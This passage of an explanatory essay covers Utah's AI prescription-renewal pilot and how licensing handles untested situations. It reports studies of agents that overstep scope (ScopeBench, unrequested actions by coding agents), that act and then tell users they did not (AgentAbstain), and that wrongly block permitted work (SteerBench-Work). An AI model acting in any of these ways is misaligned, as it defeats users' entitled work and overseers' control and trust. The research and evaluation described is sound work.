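The state was comfortable with the unnecessary escalations, writing in its data sheet that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That could be risky if the AI can't tell necessary escalations from unnecessary ones. If it approved a random half of the 28 cases it now escalates, about 4 of those 14 would be cases that physicians thought it was overly cautious to escalate, but about 10 would be cases they had wanted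 to see. A tuned system would also need new results, since the published ones describe the more cautious version.

### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter dated April 20, 2026, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board called for the pilot's immediate suspension and objected that the state hadn't consulted it. The board argued that every refill requires a clinical decision about doses, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who keep refilling without that review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

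The directors of the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the state's AI office refused the next day. In the division's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, and that the system had to show consistent safety in each phase before moving on. They saw no need for a suspension because a physician was still checking every renewal. They also objected that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting.

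Their main argument addresses the fear of immediate harm but not the objection to letting the AI act alone. Phase 1 of the pilot was safe largely because the AI had no authority yet. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and that Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as no more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. But physicians would have stopped many dangerous renewals before patients received them, so this record reflects the combined performance of the AI and its reviewers.

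The status page also reported that outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found potential weaknesses, although the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

Other organizations sided with the board. In a letter to the state, the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported a suspension. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals without "clear, independently validated evidence" that they were safe, effective and equitable. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warned of "scope creep". She argued that once an AI system is in use, its vendor may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it faced at the start.

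In May the board voted unanimously to ratify its letter, this time in a public meeting. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that at least two members who hadn't signed it were present. At the June meeting, representatives of the Federation of State Medical Boards explained that its guidance treated AI as a tool to assist clinicians and did not cover autonomous use. According to the board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for that day, one member said the work had begun with "how do we do this" instead of "should we do this".

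The dispute changed how Utah reviews such proposals. The board set up a working group that meets regularly with the Utah Office of AI Policy and comments on new pilots before approval. The office also plans to have outside evaluators examine each new proposal.

### Comparison with ordinary renewals

One of the critics' main concerns was that Doctronic's system didn't have access to a patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not laboratory results, blood pressure readings or a doctor's notes. The Utah Office of AI Policy's reply, *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), acknowledges that a full record can reveal, for example, that a patient taking an antidepressant has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder.

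It then argues that ordinary renewals often happen without a full record too, as with emergency doctors and telehealth services. In primary care, a clinician covering for a colleague may work through a queue of requests with little individual review. Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of many drugs on their own authority, for 30 days or the amount last dispensed.

The memorandum acknowledges limits to this comparison. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a pharmacist may know them. A full record is also most useful in long-term treatment, which is the kind Doctronic renews.

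Another weakness is that the memorandum compares the information available to the AI and to clinicians, not the quality of their decisions. It also acknowledges that national data on how closely clinicians review renewals are limited. As with the refund clerks earlier, matching ordinary practice is a low standard if that practice is poor. A better comparison would send the same requests to Doctronic and to ordinary clinics, then have physicians with full records judge both sets of decisions without knowing which came from Doctronic.

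The office considered three policies: require access to the patient's record or a free telehealth visit, recommend one of these and note why any patient declines, or change nothing. It chose the recommendation. A requirement would shut out some people with no regular doctor, a group that makes up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate. The office also thought a requirement would add little safety, partly because the drug list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

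That last reason is doubtful. The list includes metformin and several statins, and the memorandum itself connects metformin with kidney tests and statins with liver tests. It also proposes new laboratory requirements for drugs that were already on the list:

| Drugs | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar drugs for irregular heartbeat | Remove from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding and other warning signs before every refill; limit the first refill to 30 days; require current laboratory results and regular physician visits |
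| Prednisone and methylprednisolone | Never automatically renew a short, tapering course; for long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at day 60 and then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90 |

These conditions divide permission for "prescription renewals" into many smaller permissions with different risks, as a hospital does with a surgeon's privileges. One gap is that the memorandum proposes no extra checks for ticagrelor, which is in the same class as clopidogrel on the drug list.

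The state has since removed flecainide and a headache medicine containing butalbital, a sedative, which leaves 190 drugs. The memorandum also proposed changing Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the limit lifted for renewals under the pilot.

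### The position in late 2026

The original term ended on October 24, 2026. The agreement allows Doctronic to request one extension of up to 12 months, but according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's FAQ, the office may grant two. The FAQ covers pilots announced that month, but it leaves any continuation to the office and records no decision. Whether the state extended the agreement is unconfirmed.

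It is also unclear whether the pilot has moved beyond phase 1. About seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that it was still in that phase. The FAQ explains how a group of medications can reach phase 2 but doesn't state that any has done so. The available results therefore all come from a period when physicians approved each renewal, so they don't show how the AI performs alone.

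The independent review had started by then. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists an outside evaluation and a check of Doctronic's reported data. Neither the slides nor Fierce Healthcare gives any findings. The slides do report that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. Even if the outside evaluators confirm this, agreement alone wouldn't show that the renewals are safe.

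Utah expanded the program in October 2026 with three pilots, for initial acne prescriptions, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually operate without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). The state also signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test AI tools and report back (Utah News Dispatch, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026).

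The AI in Nolla Health's acne pilot has a harder task than Doctronic's, because it diagnoses the condition and chooses the first treatment. Its permission is correspondingly narrow, covering adults with mild to moderate acne and a few drugs applied to the skin. The AI can't override *hard stops*, which are fixed rules that block or escalate cases such as pregnancy.

Unlike Doctronic's original schedule, the rules for these newer pilots include numbers. Two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. To advance, the company needs at least 95% agreement between physicians and the AI, and no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases". In the last stage, physicians audit at least 10% of cases a month and review every reported injury. A severe injury or critical system failure pauses the AI's authority and returns the pilot to full physician review.

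The 95% mark still needs a precise definition. Doctronic's results would fail it if agreement were measured against the first physician's opinion (91%), but pass if it were measured against the more favorable of two opinions (97%). The number of cases also matters. With 15 disagreements in 300 cases, agreement would be exactly 95%, but the upper bound on the disagreement rate would be 7.6%.

The rule on hard stops is even less demanding than it looks. If only 30 of the 300 patients had a condition that should trigger a stop, a perfect record on those 30 would still be compatible with missing 9.5% of such patients. Nolla could test the stops more thoroughly by running thousands of invented patients through them, since a computer can check whether a fixed rule worked. Nolla would still have to measure how often real patients fail to mention that they are pregnant.

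## How licensing handles situations no test covered

Every license permits more than its examination tested. A new driver who took the road test on a dry afternoon may legally drive in snow at night. A reactor operator who answered 75 exam questions will face events that none of them described. The refund agent will receive requests unlike any of its 300 test tasks, such as one for a heater that the manufacturer recalled that morning.

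Licensing authorities don't try to test everything. They require professionals to recognize their limits, restrict beginners, allow exceptions in emergencies and punish bad conduct afterward. Each method depends on something usually true of people but which may not be true of an AI agent or the company that operates it.

### The duty to know one's limits

An American law license covers both tax advice and murder trials. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.1 limits that permission by requiring competent representation in every case. Under its official comments, a lawyer may take an unfamiliar kind of case after studying the subject or bringing in a lawyer who knows it. In the UK, the General Medical Council tells doctors in *Good medical practice* to recognize and work within the limits of their competence. The National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States has a similar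 rule in its code.

These duties assume that professionals can tell when a case is beyond them. Davis and colleagues (2006) reviewed 20 comparisons of doctors' self-assessments with outside measures of their competence. In 13 of them, the relationship was weak, absent or inverse. The least skilled doctors and the most confident ones made some of the least accurate self-assessments.

Medicine can tolerate this because other people also notice a doctor's mistakes. A pharmacist may question a dose, or a colleague may see the patient the next day. A refund agent acting alone has no such colleagues, so the retailer relies more on the agent to recognize its limits than a hospital relies on a doctor to do so.

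### Restrictions on learners

Many places give new drivers full driving privileges in stages. In California, a driver under 18 must hold a learner's permit for six months and complete 50 hours of supervised practice, 10 of them at night. For the first year after getting a license, they may not drive between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. or carry passengers under 20 without an older licensed driver, with some exceptions.

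The evidence for such programs is good for the youngest drivers. In a Cochrane review, Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2011) found that crash rates among 16-year-olds fell by a median of 15.5% in the first year. Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) compared American states and found that stronger programs were associated with a 26% lower rate of fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers, but a 12% higher rate among 18-year-olds. Perhaps some teenagers waited until 18, when the restrictions no longer applied, and started with less practice.

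Medical graduates in the United States normally need at least a year of supervised residency before they can get a full license. Residency rules require each resident to know the limits of their authority. Farnan and colleagues (2012) reviewed studies of supervision and found that closer supervision was generally associated with better patient outcomes and better education for residents.

Supervised practice prepares people for untested situations because they develop general judgment. A driver who has braked on wet leaves will probably be more careful on ice. An agent whose model and instructions stay fixed doesn't improve during a supervised period, so the period is only a longer test, and it will usually miss rare kinds of request. If the developer trains the agent on those cases, the new version needs its own evidence.

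### Breaking a rule in an emergency

In some situations, following the rules is dangerous. *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), gives a pilot final authority over the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any of the flight rules in that part of the regulations "to the extent required to meet that emergency." The regulator can then demand a written report. A pilot who departs from an air traffic controller's clearance must also notify the controller as soon as possible, according to *Emergency Procedures* (2015), part of the FAA's manual for pilots.

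Nuclear regulators added a similar exception after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Operators there needed to isolate tanks of pressurized water before nitrogen from them entered the reactor core. Nobody had foreseen this during licensing, and the plant's technical specifications prohibited it. When it proposed the new rule, the NRC (1982) explained that existing regulations allowed no departures from a license, and that plant owners were understandably reluctant to break them. It also warned that several failures at once could make a plant's emergency procedures conflict.

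The resulting rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), lets a plant reasonably depart from its license when public safety immediately requires it and no adequate action within the license is apparent. The NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) explains that at least a licensed senior operator must approve the departure, or someone more senior if available. One commissioner had argued for senior operator approval in 1982 because ordinary operators were not trained or tested on the reasons behind the technical specifications. The NRC decided not to require its own staff's agreement, since that could shift responsibility for safety away from the plant. It planned to take enforcement action only if a departure was unreasonable in the circumstances. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* shows that newer reactors licensed under Part 53 have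 nearly the same exception.

Emergency authority assumes that the license holder understands what a rule is for and won't invent an emergency to get a job done. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, 2026) tested the second assumption on agents that look for security flaws in computer systems. Each of the 30 tasks had a goal the agent could reach only by attacking a system outside its permitted scope, so the right response was to stop. The eight models stayed within scope between 34.4% and 86.7% of the time, depending on the model. Any agent that reached the goal had violated its scope, but an AI judge had to identify the other violations, so the exact rates depend partly on the judge's accuracy.

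A refund agent with an emergency exception would also be easy to exploit. A fraudster could claim to need the money for a sick child's medicine, and the agent couldn't verify the claim. The retailer has little reason to take that risk, because a late refund rarely causes serious harm. It can let the agent halt payments on its own but require a person's approval to exceed a limit. That wouldn't be enough for an agent flying an aircraft, because it can't simply stop in midair.

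### Discipline and liability

If a license holder misjudges a new situation, authorities can act afterward. US law lets the FAA suspend or revoke a pilot's certificate when safety requires it. State medical boards can restrict or revoke a doctor's license, and injured patients can sue. Professionals who fear these penalties have a reason to ask for help before taking a risk.

An agent has no income or career to lose, so the retailer can't assume that the prospect of losing permission will make it careful. Withdrawing permission does prevent further mistakes. The company operating the agent can also be liable. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.

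Liability makes the operator careful only if the operator has to pay for most of the harm. Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses $40 refunds, and only one in 20 of the affected customers gets the decision reversed. Each error then costs the retailer $2 on average, less than the $4 it costs to have staff review a decision. The retailer would save money by leaving the errors alone, and would keep the $40 owed to each of the other 19 customers. A regulator would have to audit refusals itself or set a penalty much larger than the refund.

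Discipline after the event also works best when one person's mistake affects a limited number of cases. Suppose the heater recall leads to 1,000 refund requests in a week. If clerks decide them separately and each decision has a 5% chance of being wrong, they will make about 50 errors and almost certainly fewer than 80. If the agent treats all 1,000 requests alike and has a 5% chance of misunderstanding the recall, the average is also 50 errors, but the agent will probably make none and has a 5% chance of getting all 1,000 wrong.

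Clerks can share a mistaken belief too, and different copies of an agent don't always decide alike. Still, if the retailer first hears of the problem after three days, the agent may have repeated the mistake more than 400 times. One correction can fix every copy, which is easier than retraining a department, but it comes too late for the customers already affected. A daily limit on total payments reduces the loss even before anyone notices the recall.

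### Stopping safely

Automated vehicles deal more directly with conditions outside their operational design domain. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane, requires a system that reaches its limits to ask the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must begin a *minimum risk maneuver*, normally slowing to a stop, but it must wait at least 10 seconds after the request. A vehicle with no driver has to reach a safe state itself.

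Pulling over to stop is safe in most situations but can be harmful in an unforeseen one. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped, misidentified the collision as a side impact, and then pulled toward the curb with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles, all of which could have made the same mistake.

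For the refund agent, a safe stop usually means leaving the money where it is, giving the case and its history to staff, and telling the customer when to expect a reply. The agent has to stop before an irreversible step. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AI travel agents that canceled a customer's flight, only then noticed contradictory instructions about rebooking, and stopped, leaving the customer with no flight. The designer can prevent this by having the agent check every condition before making any change. The agent also needs a limit on repeated attempts, as in the delegation policy of Arora and colleagues.

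Escalation helps only if someone is available to take the case. During a San Francisco power outage in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis encountered thousands of dark traffic lights. They could treat these as four-way stops but sometimes sent remote staff a confirmation request. The company reported that a spike in these requests had delayed some replies and added to congestion. New situations often affect many cases at once, so escalations may arrive together.

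*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies how agents should share one person's limited attention, because each question delays the answers to others. One example is the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, whose customer-service agents follow escalation rules with thresholds that staff can adjust when busy. A retailer that relaxed its thresholds during a rush would let its agent handle more doubtful cases just when something unusual might be happening, so making customers wait would usually be safer.

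The person also has to be able to solve the problem. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba. When a request exceeded the agent's abilities, a human who took over could compensate, though the conversation took longer. Human help was much less effective once the customer had become upset. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) adds that automation can leave people with rare, difficult cases while taking away the routine practice they need to handle those cases. The retailer could give staff a share of ordinary requests to keep them in practice.

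### Searching for unknown hazards

A vehicle can stop for an unfamiliar situation only if something in the system detects it. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as low sun hiding a pedestrian from a working camera. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them:

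| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Confirm by testing | No immediate danger |
| **Hazardous** | Redesign or restrict the system | Search for them |

Developers search for unknown hazards by analyzing what could mislead each sensor, combining conditions in simulation and driving for long periods on public roads. They continue to monitor vehicles after release. Once they find a hazard, they can test for it and fix it. The standard requires developers to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, because no search can show that every hazard has been found.

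A statistical method by Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives a rough idea of how much is left. If someone sorts $n$ randomly drawn cases into kinds, and $f_1$ kinds appear exactly once, the chance that the next case is of a kind not yet seen is approximately

$$P(\text{new kind}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose staff sort 3,000 archived refund requests and find 24 kinds that appear only once. They can then estimate that about 0.8% of further requests, or 160 a month, will be of kinds missing from those 3,000. The estimate depends on how finely staff divide the requests, and it assumes that live requests resemble the archive. It also doesn't show which new kinds are harmful. Most of the 160 may be easy to handle, but one could cost the retailer more than all the others combined.

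### How to test escalation

An ordinary test gives an agent no credit for recognizing that it should not act. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) examined 12 benchmarks for agents that analyze satellite images and found that nine never tested whether the agent could decline. To test escalation, evaluators must deliberately include cases that the agent should hand over.

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose making such cases by changing one feature of an ordinary task while leaving it plausible. They describe four kinds of change, which the retailer could apply as follows:

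- **Meaning:** the customer asks to "cancel it" when "it" could be an order or a subscription.
- **Evidence:** the only refund policy the agent can find has expired.
- **Method:** the normal refund tool is unavailable, but the agent could issue a gift card without keeping a proper record.
- **Authority:** the order belongs to a reseller, whose requests the agent has no permission to settle.

They also define four measures. *Escalation precision* is the share of escalations in which a person's review changed the outcome or confirmed that approval was necessary. *Escalation recall* is the share of cases needing escalation that the agent escalated before acting. The *false-autonomy rate* is the share of unauthorized actions that the agent carried out without escalating. The *over-escalation rate* is the share of cases that the agent escalated despite having permission to settle them.

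Suppose the retailer mixes 60 planted cases, 15 of each kind, with 240 ordinary ones, and gets these results:

| Agent's response | Ordinary cases | Planted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Settled the request | 216 | 9 |
| Escalated | 24 | 48 |
| Stopped without telling anyone | 0 | 3 |

Precision is 48 out of 72 escalations, or 67%, and recall is 48 out of 60 planted cases, or 80%. If each planted case invites one unauthorized action, the false-autonomy rate is 9 out of 60, or 15%. The remaining 5% are the three silent stops, which caused no wrong payment but would have left the customers waiting. The agent needlessly escalated 10% of the ordinary cases.

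Precision would be much lower in use, because planted cases make up a fifth of the test. Suppose only 2% of live requests, or 400 a month, need escalation. With the same behavior, the results would be:

| | Test | Live month |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that need escalation | 60 of 300 | 400 of 20,000 |
| Correct escalations | 48 | 320 |
| Needless escalations | 24 | 1,960 |
| Precision | 67% | 14% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
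| Unauthorized settlements | 9 | 60 |

Staff would see six needless escalations for every necessary one, and might start approving escalations without much thought. The estimate of 60 unauthorized settlements a month is also quite uncertain. With 9 failures in 60 test cases, the upper bound on the false-autonomy rate is about 25%, or 100 settlements a month. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), which tested agents on 144 workplace scenarios, acknowledges that its mix of planted problems doesn't match real frequencies and suggests using logs of live agents to correct this.

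An agent's escalations can all be justified even when it fails to escalate most of its errors. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) tested a fraud-investigation agent on 60 cases, of which it decided 21 wrongly. The agent escalated only two cases. Both were among the errors, but it did not escalate the other 19. The researchers had also devised the escalation rule after looking at the same cases, so it might do worse on new ones. In Utah's prescription pilot, by comparison, physicians considered 69% of the AI's escalations justified.

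### How well agents recognize cases they should not handle

The newest results on missing information come from *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, in which Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted three to five gaps or contradictions in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Most become apparent only after the agent starts work, and the agent can ask a simulated colleague for the answers. In the April results, four leading models solved 75–89% of tasks when they had all the information at the start, but 4–24% when they had to decide what to ask.

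The models failed in different ways. On database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 59% of them, but about two-thirds of its questions were irrelevant. Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and the improvement carried over between programming and database work.

Models have improved quickly since then. On the current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 has the top score, 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33. GPT 5.4, one of the models in the April paper, scores 9.67. The score is probably the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, but a customer's request normally gets only one. If that is what the score measures, the leader's success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from 41% to 80%, depending on how much its attempts at the same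 task differ.

*AgentAbstain* covers a wider range of reasons to stop, including failed tools, conflicting evidence and risks that emerge during the work. Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The two tasks in a pair are nearly identical, but the agent should complete one and decline or ask about the other. An agent that always acts or always declines gets no pairs right. Across 17 models, average accuracy was 80.6% on tasks the agent should complete and 59.1% on those it should not complete. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs.

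When the reason to stop appeared during the work, 74% of the agents that failed had received it in a tool's output and continued anyway. In 2.6% of the cases where they should have declined, agents took the action and then told the user they had not. A retailer that measured escalation only from the agent's messages would count these cases as successes, so it also has to check the payment records.

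Higher stakes did not make agents much more cautious. In *AgentAbstain*, agents declined about as often when a task would change records as when it only asked for a report. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave agents vague instructions for managing computer systems, and between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs crossed at least one safety boundary. Signs that a mistake would do widespread damage barely reduced the agents' willingness to act.

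*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) found that models often blocked actions they should have allowed. The models read descriptions of 106 workplace actions, with the available evidence, and were asked only whether each action should go ahead. Across 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, they wrongly blocked 28.1% of permitted actions and wrongly allowed 1.0% of unsafe ones. For example, all 30 combinations blocked a batch of 12,400 debt notices based on an unlawful calculation, but 24 also blocked a single notice that had passed every legal check.

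The size of the imbalance is uncertain. The test software added risk warnings to 17 scenarios by matching keywords, and excluding those scenarios lowers the rate of wrongly blocked actions to 19.4%. The permitted cases may also have been harder than the unsafe ones.

The results may differ from those of *AgentAbstain* partly because a model in *SteerBench-Work* only has to judge an action that someone else proposes, while in *AgentAbstain* it has to interrupt its own work. The tests use different cases, so this is only a plausible explanation, but it supports having a separate model check each payment before it happens. That model would probably send staff many harmless cases. Serdar and Mertayak cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests, which suggests how routine such approvals can become.

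Stating the agent's limits explicitly also helps. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which the coding agent Claude Code took no unrequested actions when its instructions stated the permitted scope. When the experimenters removed that statement, the agent took unrequested actions in 17.1% of cases. The retailer should therefore write down every limit it can think of, but it can't assume the agent will infer any it leaves out.

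### Teaching an agent when to escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, treat escalation as a comparison of costs. If asking a person costs $c_\ell$, a wrong action costs $c_w$ and the person always decides correctly, the agent should escalate whenever its probability of being right is below

Models come with very different escalation thresholds. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and found the level at which each escalated half the time. That level was about 55% for GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, and above 90% for four others. Size and model family did not predict the threshold. The models also overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the model-condition combinations tested.

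Training Qwen3.5-9B to compare expected costs step by step nearly eliminated the threshold problem. When the prompt gave the probability of being right, the trained model made the right choice almost every time, even in a field missing from its training. When the prompt omitted that probability, the model made one up, and its accuracy fell to about 84%. A probability estimated from past requests may not apply to unfamiliar ones, so an agent could follow the cost rule perfectly and still settle a recalled-heater request because it wrongly estimates a 99% chance of being right.

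### The regress

Testing escalation on planted cases brings back the original problem, because those cases are a finite sample of the situations that people can imagine. If the refund agent escalated all 60, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 4.9%, but only for cases that the same writers would produce in the same way.

Suppose 70% of the live cases that need escalation resemble planted ones, and the agent recognizes 95% of those. Its overall recall is

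$$r = 0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times r_{\text{new}}$$

where $r_{\text{new}}$ is its recall on kinds nobody planted. Since $r_{\text{new}}$ could be anything from 0 to 100%, overall recall could be anywhere from 66.5% to 96.5%. Thousands more planted cases of the same kinds would not narrow that range. The retailer also doesn't know that the share is 70%.

Two teams working independently can help estimate how many kinds of case both have missed. If each lists 40 kinds and 20 appear on both lists, a method that biologists use to count animals estimates the total at 40 × 40 / 20, or 80 kinds. The teams have listed 60 between them, so about 20 are missing. People with similar experience tend to think of the same cases, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

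The retailer can also withhold whole kinds of case from the developer, as with item forms, and test the agent on those. The training results of Trinh and colleagues and of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju suggest that some of the skill carries over to new fields. Testing on withheld kinds gives better evidence of how the agent handles novel situations than another test on familiar kinds, but it still covers only cases that somebody imagined.

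Human licensing has the same regress. Authorities accept it because they have long experience of how trained people behave in surprising situations, and because one professional can handle only so many cases before someone notices a mistake. The retailer has neither assurance with a new agent, but it can limit the damage with rules that don't require the agent to recognize anything. The $500 cap would hold during the heater recall even if the agent had misunderstood every recall message.
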